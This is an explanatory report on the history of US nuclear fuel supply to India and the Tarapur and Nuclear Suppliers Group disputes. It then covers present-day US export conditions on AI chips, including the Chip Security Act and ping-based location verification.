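President Carter tried to keep supplying India with fuel while he negotiated. In April 1978 he overruled the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which had not approved a licence for one shipment. In his message to Congress, *Export of Special Nuclear Material* (1978), Carter called the fuel "an existing commitment" that was important to India's power supply, and said he would use the time to seek full-scope safeguards. The House of Representatives voted 227 to 181 against blocking the shipment, according to the League of Conservation Voters scorecard *Uranium Export to India* (1978).

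India requested 19 tonnes of fuel for each of the next two shipments, according to ThePrint, and the NRC received the licence applications in September 1978 and August 1979. Both applications met the law's deadline, but neither shipment had left by March 1980, when the full-scope condition began to cover earlier applications too. In *Application of Sections 127 and 128 of the Atomic Energy Act*, the NRC's general counsel, Bickwit (1980), identified the full-scope requirement as the primary legal issue.

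The State Department held that the requirement did not apply, but on 16 May 1980 the NRC voted unanimously against both licences. India had reason to feel cheated, because it had filed the first application 20 months earlier and could not ship the fuel until American officials licensed it.

Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser, warned him of the political cost of overruling the commission again. In *Memorandum From the President’s Assistant for National Security Affairs*, he reported that Representative Jonathan Bingham would introduce a resolution to stop the shipments. Bingham suggested submitting only the older application, or submitting the two separately, because Congress might see them differently. Carter authorised both in June.

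Congress nearly blocked the shipments. The House voted 298 to 98 against them, and the Senate Foreign Relations Committee also opposed them. Blocking them required both chambers to disapprove, so the decision fell to the full Senate. According to a New York Times report quoted in the State Department's *Editorial Note*, the president telephoned wavering senators from Air Force One. On 24 September the Senate let the sale go ahead by 48 votes to 46, a result that two senators could have reversed by changing sides.

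Carter had promised that the sale would help persuade India to accept full-scope safeguards, and the White House's *Shipment of Nuclear Fuel to India* (1980) repeated this hope after the vote, but India did not accept them. In 1982 the United States and India agreed that France would take over the supply, because France did not then require full-scope safeguards. According to a 1993 news report reposted by Sikh Heritage Education, Tarapur had run on French uranium since 1983 at American request. The existing IAEA safeguards continued. The United States had avoided outright breaking either its law or its promise to supply fuel, and India had kept its other plants closed to inspectors.

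#### Who was in the right?

India had the better case on the promise of fuel. Ramey had presented the deal to Congress as a long-term assurance, and Carter later acknowledged the commitment. The agreement expressly made equipment exports subject to American laws and licensing, but its article on fuel contains no such condition. India had also promised to use only American fuel, which left it very vulnerable when the United States changed its terms.

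Americans could reply that India had changed the circumstances with its 1974 test, which drew on American heavy water despite American warnings. Congress could reasonably want more protection before sending more uranium. But India had not broken the safeguards at Tarapur, and these concerns were an argument for renegotiating the deal or ending it openly.

The United States was still approving fuel shipments to Tarapur in 1978 and 1980, and French fuel then kept the station running. Indian writers have sometimes overstated the harm. Chellaney (2010), in *Full official text and key features of U.S.-India reprocessing agreement*, writes that the United States cut off supply in the mid-1970s and left Tarapur "high and dry". The damage was to India's trust in American promises, and Chellaney worried in 2010 that the United States had again kept a right to suspend its consent unilaterally.

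#### The quarrel over spent fuel

The spent fuel contained plutonium, which India wanted to extract. Under the 1963 agreement, India could reprocess the fuel at home if both governments determined that safeguards could be effectively applied. The United States would not make that determination, so the spent fuel piled up at Tarapur.

India also claimed that once the agreement expired in 1993, it could use the plutonium however it liked, even in weapons. The Wisconsin Project, an American group that campaigned against proliferation, argued in *Tarapur* (1984) that India had no such right and that its stated intention to ignore its obligations was already a breach. In *Stopping the Indian Bomb*, the group traced how uranium then being enriched for Tarapur could pass through the reactors and finish cooling at about the time the agreement ended.

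The agreement's text supports each side in part. Reprocessing required a joint determination, so India could not proceed alone. But the two governments had to determine only whether safeguards would work, which gave the United States a weak basis for refusing on wider grounds. India's reading of what would happen after 1993 was at least plausible, because the agreement was to stay in force for 30 years and no clause expressly extends the peaceful-use guarantee beyond that. The United States had sold decades' worth of fuel without settling in writing what would happen to the plutonium after the agreement expired.

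India never tested its claim. It agreed to interim arrangements with the IAEA in late 1993, and then to a new agreement that kept the Tarapur material under safeguards from 1 March 1994 (IAEA 1994). Down To Earth's *US lifts embargo* (1994) reported that the United States had in turn conceded India's right to reprocess, an inference from the IAEA's approval of a plan to use fuel containing plutonium at Tarapur. The United States gave formal advance consent to reprocessing only in 2010, and for two new Indian plants that would be under safeguards.

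### Pakistan, Brazil, Argentina and South Africa

Other countries used the language of discrimination for different purposes. Pakistan was ambivalent at first. Ozga lists it among the states that saw a need for safeguards in 1956, but also cites a Pakistani speaker among those who complained about sovereignty and economic imperialism. By 1959 Pakistan was among the Board members resisting the agency's inspection plans. It later said repeatedly that it would join the NPT or accept full-scope safeguards if India did, so its main complaint was about being bound when its rival was not. India would not agree, partly because such a deal would have done nothing about China's weapons.

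Argentina and Brazil sided with India and France in 1959 against safeguards on successive generations of material. Both later refused to join the NPT, which they called discriminatory, and built enrichment plants that inspectors could not enter. They were also rivals with reason to wonder about each other's nuclear work.

South Africa was a buyer but also had uranium to sell, and it did not want inspections to put off its customers. When the Board considered Japan's request for uranium, South Africa's representative called the proposed safeguards an unwise precedent and questioned whether so small a quantity justified them. The objection was commercial, though South Africa's secret weapons programme later gave it a military reason to object as well.

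Argentina, Brazil and South Africa all moved to full-scope safeguards in 1991, mainly because their security and politics had changed. Argentina returned to civilian government in 1983 and Brazil in 1985. Their presidents visited each other's enrichment plants, and in 1991 the two countries set up a joint agency to inspect each other before signing a full-scope agreement with the IAEA that December. Mutual inspection partly addressed the old complaint of discrimination, since each country was both inspector and inspected. In South Africa, President F. W. de Klerk ended the weapons programme after taking office in 1989. Cuban troops were leaving Angola, the Cold War was ending, and de Klerk wanted to bring his country out of isolation. Supplier pressure made it harder for all three countries to hold out, but it had failed for years to change their policies.

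### Principle and bargaining

India kept refusing full-scope safeguards even though this meant losing its American fuel and, after 1992, access to most new reactors from abroad. That suggests its objection was a matter of principle rather than a bargaining position. India later opened more of its civilian plants to safeguards, but only as part of a deal that included a waiver from the suppliers in 2008. However, the refusal also protected India's freedom to make weapons, so a sincere belief in equality and a wish for a bomb would have led to the same policy.

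India's objections to item-specific safeguards look more like bargaining. India argued for a system of voluntary promises in 1960 but accepted inspectors three years later to get a power station on good credit terms. Ozga finds that buyers could reduce controls by playing suppliers off against each other, delaying until they got a better offer, and complaining in international meetings that safeguards were excessive. India did all three. This doesn't make the complaint about unequal treatment false, and the suppliers' own records show that they expected the complaint.

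The complaints changed outcomes mostly when the country making them had something the suppliers wanted, as West Germany, Japan and Euratom's members did. In 1956 India was one of the twelve negotiators and had a following among new states, and it won the phrase that kept whole programmes outside the statute's reach. It could delay and weaken the 1961 rules but not prevent them, and it failed to bring the nuclear powers' weapons under inspection.

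## What happened when suppliers made exceptions to their own rule?

In 2008, India won a formal exemption from the 1992 rule requiring full-scope safeguards. Russia and China had already supplied countries that refused such safeguards, arguing that the rule allowed it. They could argue this because the rule exempted existing agreements and safety-related sales, and no outside body could decide whether a particular sale qualified.

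### Old contracts and a safety exception

In November 1988 the Soviet Union agreed to build two 1,000-megawatt reactors at Kudankulam in southern India. The Soviet Union collapsed before work began. Russia revived the project in a supplement signed in June 1998, a month after India tested nuclear weapons again. Russia said the original agreement predated the full-scope condition, while the United States objected that the supplement amounted to a new deal.

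World Nuclear Association's *Nuclear Power in India* notes that the 1988 agreement required India to return the used fuel, but the supplement let India keep and reprocess it. That is a large concession to make under an old contract. The reactors are, however, under IAEA safeguards. Construction began in 2002.

Russia also began supplying fuel to the Tarapur power station in 2001, after France and then China had done so. China was outside the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) at the time. Russia relied on the safety exception, but it is hard to see how the exception covered ordinary fuel, since a reactor that runs out of fuel stops generating electricity but does not endanger anyone. Most other NSG members had told Russia in December 2000 that the shipment would be inconsistent with its commitments. Late in 2004 Russia deferred to the group and refused to send more fuel, but in March 2006 it agreed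 to resume.

China agreed in 1991 to build a 300-megawatt reactor at Chashma in Pakistan. When it joined the NSG in 2004, it told the other members that its earlier commitments to Pakistan included a second reactor there, and they accepted this. In October 2008, Pakistan announced two more Chinese reactors at Chashma. The legal argument was that the earlier cooperation covered these too, although China had not mentioned them in 2004. In public, Chinese officials said little more than that the sale was peaceful, under IAEA safeguards and consistent with China's obligations. The United States replied that China needed the group's consent. China went ahead without it, and later built two reactors of about 1,100 megawatts each at Karachi. A fifth reactor at Chashma has been under construction since December 2024.

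All these reactors are under item-specific safeguards, so the sellers met the pre-1992 standard. But each new reactor made it harder to believe that the seller was only finishing what it had promised.

### How India got its exemption

#### The joint statement of July 2005

President George W. Bush wanted closer relations with India, partly to balance China's growing power. On 18 July 2005, he and Prime Minister Manmohan Singh announced a bargain. Bush would ask Congress to change American law and other suppliers to change their rules. India would separate its civilian nuclear facilities from its military ones, place the civilian ones under IAEA safeguards, and sign an Additional Protocol. It would also continue its moratorium on nuclear tests, keep enrichment and reprocessing technology from states that lacked it, and work for a treaty to end production of bomb material.

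India did not have to stop making such material in the meantime. The Indian government's separation plan, *Implementation of the India-United States Joint Statement of July 18, 2005* (Ministry of External Affairs, 2006), records that both sides agreed the purpose was not to constrain the weapons programme.

#### The separation plan of March 2006

India had 22 thermal power reactors running or under construction, and offered 14 of them for safeguards by 2014. Four of the 14 were already under inspection, and the two Russian reactors at Kudankulam would have been inspected anyway. The deal therefore added only eight reactors, all built by India and each producing 220 megawatts.

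India alone decided which facilities were civilian. It excluded any facility located in a larger "hub of strategic significance", even if that facility did no military work. It also excluded its fast breeder reactors, and promised that in 2010 it would shut down CIRUS, the reactor that was the source of the plutonium for the 1974 test. It would accept safeguards at the Tarapur reprocessing plant only in "campaign" mode, that is, for particular runs of fuel.

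India had also learned from the Tarapur fuel dispute, and it secured a US promise to support an Indian fuel reserve that could last the lifetime of the reactors. If supplies failed anyway, the two governments would call together friendly suppliers, such as Russia, France and Britain, to restore them.

#### The American law of December 2006

Congress passed the Henry J. Hyde Act, which let the president waive the full-scope requirement for India once India had produced a credible separation plan and concluded its safeguards agreement, and the NSG had agreed to an exemption by consensus. The waiver would end if India tested a nuclear device. Congress also wanted any fuel reserve limited to reasonable operating needs, because a large reserve would let India test and then keep its reactors running through a fuel cut-off. That limit was hard to reconcile with a reserve for the reactors' lifetime.

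The Congressional Research Service (2006) pointed out that the administration was asking for a lower level of assurance than full-scope safeguards gave. It also reported that experts advised looking at the types of facilities in the plan, not just the number, because some types pose greater risks than others.

#### The agreement with the IAEA

The IAEA's Board approved India's safeguards agreement on 1 August 2008, and it entered into force on 11 May 2009. The IAEA's *Agreement between the Government of India and the International Atomic Energy Agency* (2009), known as INFCIRC/754, is item-specific, but India can add a facility by notifying the agency "on the basis of its sole determination". As in older item-specific agreements, safeguards also cover imports that suppliers require to be safeguarded and anything India produces with them.

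The preamble to India's safeguards agreement allows India to take "corrective measures" to keep its reactors running if foreign fuel stops arriving, but doesn't define them. India could argue that these measures include withdrawing a reactor from safeguards and running it on its own uranium. The agreement's stated purpose, to prevent the withdrawal of safeguarded material from civilian use, weighs against that argument, as does India's earlier promise of safeguards "in perpetuity". Nobody has had to settle the question.

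Suppliers to India get less information than the United States got under its 1963 agreement with Japan. The International Atomic Energy Agency sends India's inventory only to India, once a year or on request, so suppliers that want to track their own uranium have to arrange it separately. Canada and Australia each negotiated uranium arrangements with India.

#### The suppliers' decision of September 2008

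The NSG works by consensus, so any one of its 45 members could have blocked the exemption. A first meeting in August failed. Austria, Ireland, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway and Switzerland wanted stricter terms, including an end to trade if India tested a nuclear weapon and a ban on selling it enrichment and reprocessing technology. WILPF, a women's peace organisation, accused the United States of strong-arming six governments that objected.

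On 5 September India's foreign minister, Pranab Mukherjee, publicly repeated his country's commitments, and the members of the Nuclear Suppliers Group adopted the exemption the next day. It allowed them to supply India's safeguarded civilian programme "notwithstanding" the paragraphs that contained the full-scope condition. They based the decision on essentially the same promises India had made in 2005. Rediff's *No direct reference to nuclear tests in NSG waiver document* (2008) points out that the text does not directly mention future tests. The text also allows for members' "national positions", so each government could decide for itself how to respond if India tested.

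Congress approved the bilateral agreement for cooperation within a month, and the two governments signed it on 10 October.

### What inspectors can now see

India brought its facilities under safeguards in stages, and the IAEA published 11 additions to the list of safeguarded facilities between November 2009 and January 2023. *भारत-अमेरिका परमाणु समझौते का प्रभाव* (2026), a Department of Atomic Energy reply to parliament, lists 16 operating reactors under safeguards, with a capacity of 6,380 megawatts. The whole fleet has 24 reactors and a capacity of 8,780 megawatts, so eight reactors are outside safeguards. The reply's table omits Rajasthan 1, a safeguarded reactor that has not run since 2004.

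| Power reactors in 2026 | Capacity, megawatts | Under safeguards? |
|---|---|---|
| Tarapur 1–2, Rajasthan 2 | 520 | Yes, since before the deal |
| Kudankulam 1–2 | 2,000 | Yes, as Russian imports |
| Rajasthan 3–6, Kakrapar 1–2, Narora 1–2 | 1,760 | Yes, under the 2006 plan |
| Kakrapar 3–4, Rajasthan 7 | 2,100 | Yes, added since |
| Kaiga 1–4, Madras 1–2, Tarapur 3–4 | 2,400 | No |
| Prototype fast breeder at Kalpakkam | 500 | No; first chain reaction in April 2026 |

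According to India's separation plan, 19 per cent of its thermal reactor capacity was under safeguards in 2006, and the share was expected to reach 65 per cent by 2014. The share is now about 73 per cent. India had a practical reason to put the three new 700-megawatt reactors under safeguards, because only safeguarded reactors may burn imported uranium.

The breeder matters more than its size suggests because it can make plutonium well suited to weapons. Its core burns plutonium, and uranium in the surrounding blanket of uranium and thorium turns into the weapons-suitable material. The plan also did not separate facilities cleanly. The Belfer Center's *The Three Overlapping Streams of India's Nuclear Power Programs* finds that the plan produced a third category of facilities, civilian but without safeguards, and that the overlaps between the three categories are not transparent.

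India's Additional Protocol, in force since 2014, is narrower than the standard version and does not let inspectors search for undeclared activities. However, India is the only one of the three states with item-specific agreements to have accepted a protocol.

### Had the boycott failed?

Supporters of the exemption argued that decades of refusing to sell to India had neither stopped its weapons programme nor opened its plants to inspectors. They said inspectors would see more if suppliers traded with India. India did build and test weapons during the boycott, and the deal did bring inspectors into plants that India had always kept closed.

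The boycott was hurting India when suppliers lifted it. The World Nuclear Association reports that Indian reactors ran at about half their capacity in mid-2008 because the country was short of uranium. Suppliers gave up their influence when it was unusually strong. They might have held out for more, such as an end to India's production of bomb material. But India had refused larger demands for 30 years and might have put up with the shortage while it opened new mines.

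India imported 18,843 tonnes of uranium between 2008–09 and 2024–25, according to the Department of Atomic Energy's *परमाणु ऊर्जा उत्पादन* (2026). Reactors on imported fuel generated 39,180 million kilowatt-hours in 2024–25, or 69 per cent of India's nuclear electricity. Canada, which had ended cooperation after the 1974 test, supplied nearly 3,000 tonnes over three years, according to Engineering News' *India continues with major nuclear energy development programme* (2022).

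Critics answered that each tonne of imported uranium frees a tonne of Indian uranium for bombs. By a rough calculation, the eight reactors added under the plan burn about 300 tonnes of natural uranium a year at full power. Dhruva, the research reactor that makes most of India's weapons plutonium, needs about a tenth of that. India could therefore have kept Dhruva running without the deal by idling one or two power reactors. The exemption spared India that choice, but it probably did not remove the main limit on bomb production, which was the number of suitable reactors.

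### Did the exemption weaken the rule for everyone else?

On the day of the decision, the Arms Control Association's *Statement on Civil Nuclear Cooperation with India* (2008) called the decision "a nonproliferation disaster of historic proportions". In *Parsing the Separation Plan*, the Indian analyst Chari (2006) had already written with approval that India would gain the privileges of a nuclear-weapon state without joining the NPT or accepting full-scope safeguards.

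The NPT requires safeguards on what a supplier exports, and the exemption for India kept those, so the Women's International League for Peace and Freedom (WILPF) went too far in saying that the exemption broke the treaty. But the suppliers did go back on a political commitment, because the treaty's members had agreed in 1995 that new supply arrangements should require full-scope safeguards. Countries that had given up the option of nuclear weapons to qualify for nuclear trade could reasonably feel that India had got the same trade while giving up less.

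Pakistan asked for the same treatment as India. Bush refused during a visit to Islamabad in March 2006, saying that the two countries had different needs and histories. Pakistan's history included the network run by the engineer A. Q. Khan, which had sold enrichment technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. This was a good reason to distinguish between the two countries, but the suppliers made an exception for India by name instead of writing a general test that India met and Pakistan did not.

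Pakistan then turned to China. The announcement of two more reactors at Chashma came in October 2008, a month after India's exemption. Despite the timing, the exemption probably did not cause the Chinese sales, because China and Pakistan had already discussed further reactors, and China had found a legal argument for the second Chashma reactor in 2004. But the exemption made American objections to the sales much less persuasive.

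From 2009 onwards, Pakistan also cited the Indian deal when it blocked negotiations on the treaty to end production of bomb material. Because those negotiations have never started, India has not had to give up anything to keep its promise to work for the treaty.

The rush of further exemptions that some feared has not happened. Israel suggested criteria that would have let it trade too, but the group did not adopt them. In 2011 members tightened their guidelines so that only NPT parties should receive enrichment and reprocessing technology. This took back part of what India thought it had won, and Indian officials complained.

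#### India's attempt to join the group

The United States endorsed Indian membership in the Nuclear Suppliers Group in 2010, and India applied in May 2016. Pakistan applied a week later. At the group's meeting in Seoul that June, China insisted that members first agree on rules for admitting any country outside the NPT. Several other members also wanted general criteria before they considered a particular applicant. Rafael Grossi, who had chaired the group and now heads the IAEA, circulated a draft set of commitments that December, but members did not agree on it.

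China's position suits its ally Pakistan, but the demand for membership criteria is sensible. As a member, India could veto Pakistan's admission and would help run a rule that it does not meet. Ten years later, members still have not agreed to admit India, although they were willing to trade with it despite its refusal to accept full-scope safeguards.

### Who sold India reactors?

Russia is the only foreign supplier that has started building reactors in India since the 2008 exemption. It has four under construction at Kudankulam, and the World Nuclear Association describes the first two as falling within the scope of the 1988 agreement between India and the Soviet Union. Russia might therefore have claimed the right to build those two without the exemption.

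French and American companies got sites in India but no contracts to build reactors. An Indian law of 2010 let a plant's operator recover damages from its suppliers after an accident, an unusual provision internationally. India's Department of Atomic Energy blames liability problems for delays to the French project at Jaitapur and the American one at Kovvada. Japanese companies have done no better. Their government signed an agreement with India in 2016, but Jiji Press's *Little Progress Seen in Japan's Nuclear Plant Exports to India* (2026) found no concrete progress a decade later.

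India replaced the liability law in December 2025 with the SHANTI Act. CSIS's *Back in Play* explains that suppliers are now liable to the operator only if their contract expressly provides for it, and that private companies may own and run reactors. The act caps the operator's liability at between about $12 million and $360 million, depending on plant size. The government aims to have 100 gigawatts of nuclear capacity by 2047, more than 11 times today's capacity.

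American companies have made some progress. *U.S. Firm Approved to Build Nuclear Reactors in India* (Shetty, 2025) reports that the Department of Energy cleared Holtec in March 2025 to share its small reactor design with three companies in India. Two months earlier, the Commerce Department had removed three Indian state bodies from its export control list, although all three work on both civilian and military projects. A second American company, Clean Core, has permission to share technology for a thorium-based fuel. *U.S.-India Civil Nuclear Cooperation Advances Along Two Tracks* (Manve) reports that the board of India's largest power producer approved buying a stake in the company.

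India has now proposed conditions too. *India begins public consultation on SHANTI Bill rules* (World Nuclear News, 2026) reports that draft rules published in August would require a foreign reactor design to be approved by its home regulator and already operating somewhere. The large French and American designs could meet that requirement, but Holtec's could not until the company has one running.

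In March 2026 the Indian government told parliament it was still discussing a project proposal for Kovvada with its American partners. Russia may sell India more reactors first. On 30 November the head of Rosatom, Russia's state nuclear company, said an agreement on a new Indian site for large and small reactors was ready, according to РИА Новости's *Россия и Индия договорились о сооружении АЭС большой и малой мощности* (2026). India had not yet approved or signed it.

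## What conditions are attached to exported AI chips today?

As of early December 2026, no American statute requires an exported AI chip to carry anything that reveals its location. Exporters need a licence to sell the most advanced chips to China and some other countries, and the government can attach conditions to that licence. Congress is close to passing a chip mandate, a rule that exported chips must carry, or be covered by, a security mechanism. Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, has decided to require some foreign customers to use its tracking software.

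### What the law requires now

The United States has restricted exports of its most advanced AI chips to China since 2022. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issues the licences and looks for violations. Jacob Feldgoise of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) says in *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) that the bureau relies on trade data, intelligence, industry tips, companies' own disclosures and checks on buyers abroad. These methods have led to indictments, but they don't track each chip. Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, says in AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* that the bureau has "no reliable way" to know where chips end up after export.

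Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025) quotes a Reuters report that US authorities have also hidden location trackers in some shipments they thought smugglers might divert. This is a police tactic rather than a condition of sale, since it works only if the buyer doesn't know about it.

In January 2026 the Commerce Department began reviewing sales of Nvidia's H200 chip to China case by case instead of presuming refusal. The H200 is one generation behind Nvidia's Blackwell line. The exporter had to show that the sales would not leave American customers short, and could ship to China no more than half the volume it sold in the United States. An independent laboratory in the United States had to confirm the chips' performance. The Chinese buyer needed procedures for screening its own customers, including those who would use the chips remotely.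 These conditions relied on certificates and paperwork.

Tang and Tran (2026) judge in *A Changing Export Control Landscape* that H200 sales help Chinese companies train leading models in the short term without weakening China's drive to make its own chips. The conditions now cover very little trade. Faisal (2026) reports in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* that Nvidia has stopped selling licensed H200s, although it earned $2.4 billion from less advanced chips in China last quarter.

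In November 2025 the Commerce Department authorised G42 of the United Arab Emirates and Humain of Saudi Arabia to buy newer chips, up to the equivalent of 35,000 Blackwell GB300s each, provided that they met security and reporting requirements. Its announcement described the requirements only in general terms, so it is hard for outsiders to judge how strict they are.

Attempts to make the buyer's government take responsibility for large orders have not lasted. In January 2025, the Biden administration issued a rule that would have capped most countries at about 50,000 advanced chips through 2027 and doubled the cap for governments that signed a security arrangement with the United States. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule. In March 2026, according to news reports, the Commerce Department withdrew a draft rule that would have required government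 assurances for large orders and site visits for some orders.

The newest rules concern Chinese companies that rent chips in other countries' data centres, which lets them train a model without importing any chips. In mid-November the Commerce Department issued an interim final rule to close an AI chip loophole, as Dille (2026) reported in *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*. On 30 November Nvidia said that it was applying the department's new remote access rules worldwide. It also supported legislation to authorise them, which suggests that their current legal basis may be open to challenge.

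### How many chips do smugglers divert?

By one estimate, smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025. According to Tavenner, those chips together had as much computing power as one or two of the largest AI supercomputers in early 2026.

Nobody has counted the smuggled chips, but indictments and investigative journalism have revealed more than ten smuggling schemes, and the chips in those schemes add up to a minimum figure. Researchers at Epoch AI and the Center for a New American Security then built statistical models to estimate the total, which depends heavily on how much smuggling goes undetected. For example, if known schemes involved 50,000 chips, the total would be 100,000 with half of all smuggling undetected and 500,000 with 90 per cent undetected.

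Individual cases show that the trade is large, whatever the total. AI Frontiers cites a New York Times report that a vendor in Shenzhen arranged a shipment worth more than $100 million. It also cites a Bloomberg report that more than 8,000 chips worth $300 million reached Russia in six months through an Indian pharmaceutical company.

The way companies sell chips makes smuggling easier. Manufacturers produce most of them outside the United States, where American officers have little power to intervene. A chip may pass through a server maker, a distributor and a reseller before it reaches its user, and a smuggler can divert it at any step. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* adds that the bureau has very few resources for tracing chips through these steps.

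### The Chip Security Act

Representative Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, introduced the *Chip Security Act* in May 2025 to deal with this problem, and Senator Tom Cotton introduced a bill in the Senate. The original House text would give the Commerce Department 180 days to require that every covered chip be fitted, before export, with a mechanism to verify its location. Licence holders would have to report promptly any credible information that a chip was in the wrong place, had gone to the wrong user, or had been tampered with. The department would also study stronger measures, including ways to verify what a chip was computing and to change how a smuggled chip worked.

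The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a looser version in March 2026. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes that version's main provisions. It changed the deadline to one year and let the department choose from several kinds of mechanism, including inspections, which the department would have to apply "to the maximum extent practicable". In June, Huizenga offered a revised text for the defence bill, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Huizenga, 2026), which the table compares with the original.

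| | May 2025 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| First requirement takes effect | Within 180 days | Within one year, after a report to Congress (210 days) and a proposed rule (270 days) |
| What the mechanism must do | Verify the chip's location | Show whether anyone has illegally diverted the chip to a "destination of concern" |
| Reports of diversion or tampering | Compulsory for licence holders | The department may require them when a mechanism fails to rule out diversion |
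| Stronger mechanisms later | Compulsory if the department finds them appropriate | Optional |
| Waiver | None | Allowed on grounds that include competitiveness and national security |

The June text accepts four kinds of mechanism:

- periodic audits or inventories at the buyer's approved site;
- periodic statements by an American company, or another that the department considers reliable, that all its chips are accounted for;
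- signals exchanged with a trusted server to check the chip's location;
- any other method that can show with "significant confidence" that nobody has diverted the chip to a destination of concern.

A destination of concern is a country under an American arms embargo, such as China, or any other country the department names. The original 2025 text was broader. If a Malaysian company secretly moved its chips to Thailand, that text would have required a licence holder that found out to report it. Under the June text, a mechanism that showed only that the chips were not in China could be enough.

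The department would have discretion to set different requirements for different regions and companies, and it would have to act only "to the extent consistent with" the recommendations in its own report to Congress. That phrase replaced the March wording about the maximum practicable extent. But to waive a requirement, the department would have to send Congress a detailed quantitative justification at least 30 days beforehand.

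The June text also says that it does not direct the department to require a kill switch, a mechanism that disables a chip outside a permitted area, or a location check that needs physical changes to hardware. This does not prohibit such measures under other laws. The requirements would not apply to chips in the United States or to chips that are neither designed nor marketed for data centres.

The department could, however, record the location and current user of every covered chip abroad, and require companies to supply this information. If it did so thoroughly, it would know more about exported chips than it ever knew about exported uranium. Buyers might also benefit, because the department would have to consider recommending looser export limits for chips with security mechanisms.

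Rehman, who disclaims any legal expertise, objects that "periodic" audits could be announced in advance, so a company could move incriminating equipment before the auditors arrived. This worry is reasonable for chips that should not be on the site, but missing chips are harder to hide because the company would have to borrow others and disguise their serial numbers. Rehman also thinks the deadlines are too long. If the June text became law this month, the first requirements could come as late as December 2027. The department could take until December 2028 to assess improvements and another two years to require them, by which time today's chips would be several generations old.

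#### The defence bill

Congress passes a defence authorisation bill every year, so members try to attach other measures to it. Chow (2026), in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, reported a move in July to include three export control measures. The House passed its version of the bill on 22 July, according to Ripon Advance's *LaHood’s priorities included in House-approved 2027 NDAA* (2026).

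The chip measures gained support in November, when Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, stepped down after reports of a relationship with a businesswoman whom US authorities suspect of spying for China. She had been an executive at Megaspeed, an Nvidia partner that the US government suspects of helping China obtain restricted chips. Beijing denies that she is a spy, and Huang has since returned to his post. Reuters' *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction* (2026) quotes the House Speaker, Mike Johnson, describing a "developing consensus" for limiting chip exports to China.

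On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, endorsed the measures for the first time, as Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) noted. Faisal, relaying Bloomberg's reporting, calls Scott the last lawmaker whose approval was needed and expected the text within days. Three measures are due to go in:

- The Chip Security Act would make the Commerce Department require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced chips sent abroad.
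- The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months and restrict remote access. It would also give Congress 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips, the same time that its atomic energy committee once had to review nuclear agreements.
- The MATCH Act would restrict sales and servicing of chipmaking machines and give allied countries 150 days to adopt similar controls.

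None of this was law on 5 December, and the negotiators could still change or drop the June wording. In 2025 Nvidia, with White House support, persuaded Congress to drop another set of limits on chip exports, the GAIN AI Act, from the defence bill.

### How a signal can show where a chip is

Ping-based location verification has attracted more attention than any other method. A trusted server at a known place sends a message to the chip and measures how long the reply takes. Because no signal travels faster than light, a quick reply proves that the chip is near the server.

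Light in an optical fibre travels about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, roughly two-thirds of its speed in empty space. The message has to go there and back, so the calculation halves the distance:

maximum distance = signal speed × (round-trip time − processing time) ÷ 2

Suppose a server in Singapore gets a reply from a chip after 6 milliseconds, and the chip needs at least 1 millisecond to compute it. The signal spent at most 5 milliseconds travelling, so the chip is no more than 200 × 5 ÷ 2 = 500 kilometres away. The Chinese island of Hainan is nearly 2,000 kilometres from Singapore, so the chip cannot be there.

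A careful verifier would account for cheaters using a radio link, which carries signals at almost the speed of light, about 300 kilometres per millisecond.

| Travel time, there and back | Maximum distance through fibre | Maximum distance at the speed of light |
|---|---|---|
| 1 ms | 100 km | 150 km |
| 5 ms | 500 km | 750 km |
| 10 ms | 1,000 km | 1,500 km |
| 20 ms | 2,000 km | 3,000 km |

The chip also has to prove its identity by signing each reply with a secret key stored inside it. Otherwise, a smuggler could leave an ordinary computer in Singapore to answer in its place. A smuggler could relay messages between Singapore and a chip in China, but the extra distance would add a noticeable delay. Copying the key out of the chip would defeat the check.

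*Location Verification for AI Chips*, a paper from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, finds this method much less precise than satellite positioning, but precise enough to enforce export controls and harder to fake. Somebody can imitate the signals a satellite receiver depends on, whereas a smuggler can delay a reply but cannot make it arrive before light could have carried it.

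A slow reply is weak evidence of where a chip is. Cables rarely follow a straight line and busy networks delay messages, so a chip that is where it should be may take 20 milliseconds to answer. A chip in Hainan could also answer in that time. The verifier can repeat the test and keep the fastest result, or use several servers and find the area where their circles overlap. Both methods help, but the location of chips near a border remains difficult to verify. Hanoi is about 140 kilometres from China, so a server there would need a reply with less than 1.4 milliseconds of travel time through fibre to rule out a move across the border.

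A ping also cannot find a chip that is switched off or disconnected. A chip that doesn't respond may have been smuggled, but it may also be in a broken machine or in a data centre that blocks outside connections for security, so someone has to check in person.

Even a perfect location check does not show who is using a chip or what they are computing. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* gives the example of a chip in Singapore, which might be running cloud services for an American company or training a model for an intermediary with ties to China. The check would still show whether the chip is in China, which is the main question under an export rule that bans sending chips there. An agreement that limited what kinds of AI anyone could train would need other evidence.

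### The CSET study of tracking methods

*Tracking AI Chips*, a 2026 CSET paper by Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen, compares five kinds of method for tracking chips: physical inspections, mail-in inspections, video inspections, inventory management tools, and geolocation. Geolocation includes satellite positioning, estimates based on the networks a chip connects to, and pings.

The researchers judged each method by whether it was verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Tavenner reports that only physical inspections and pings met all four criteria. The other methods were not secure enough, and some also fell short on verifiability or accuracy. The researchers recommend that the bureau initially let companies use any method that meets all four criteria.

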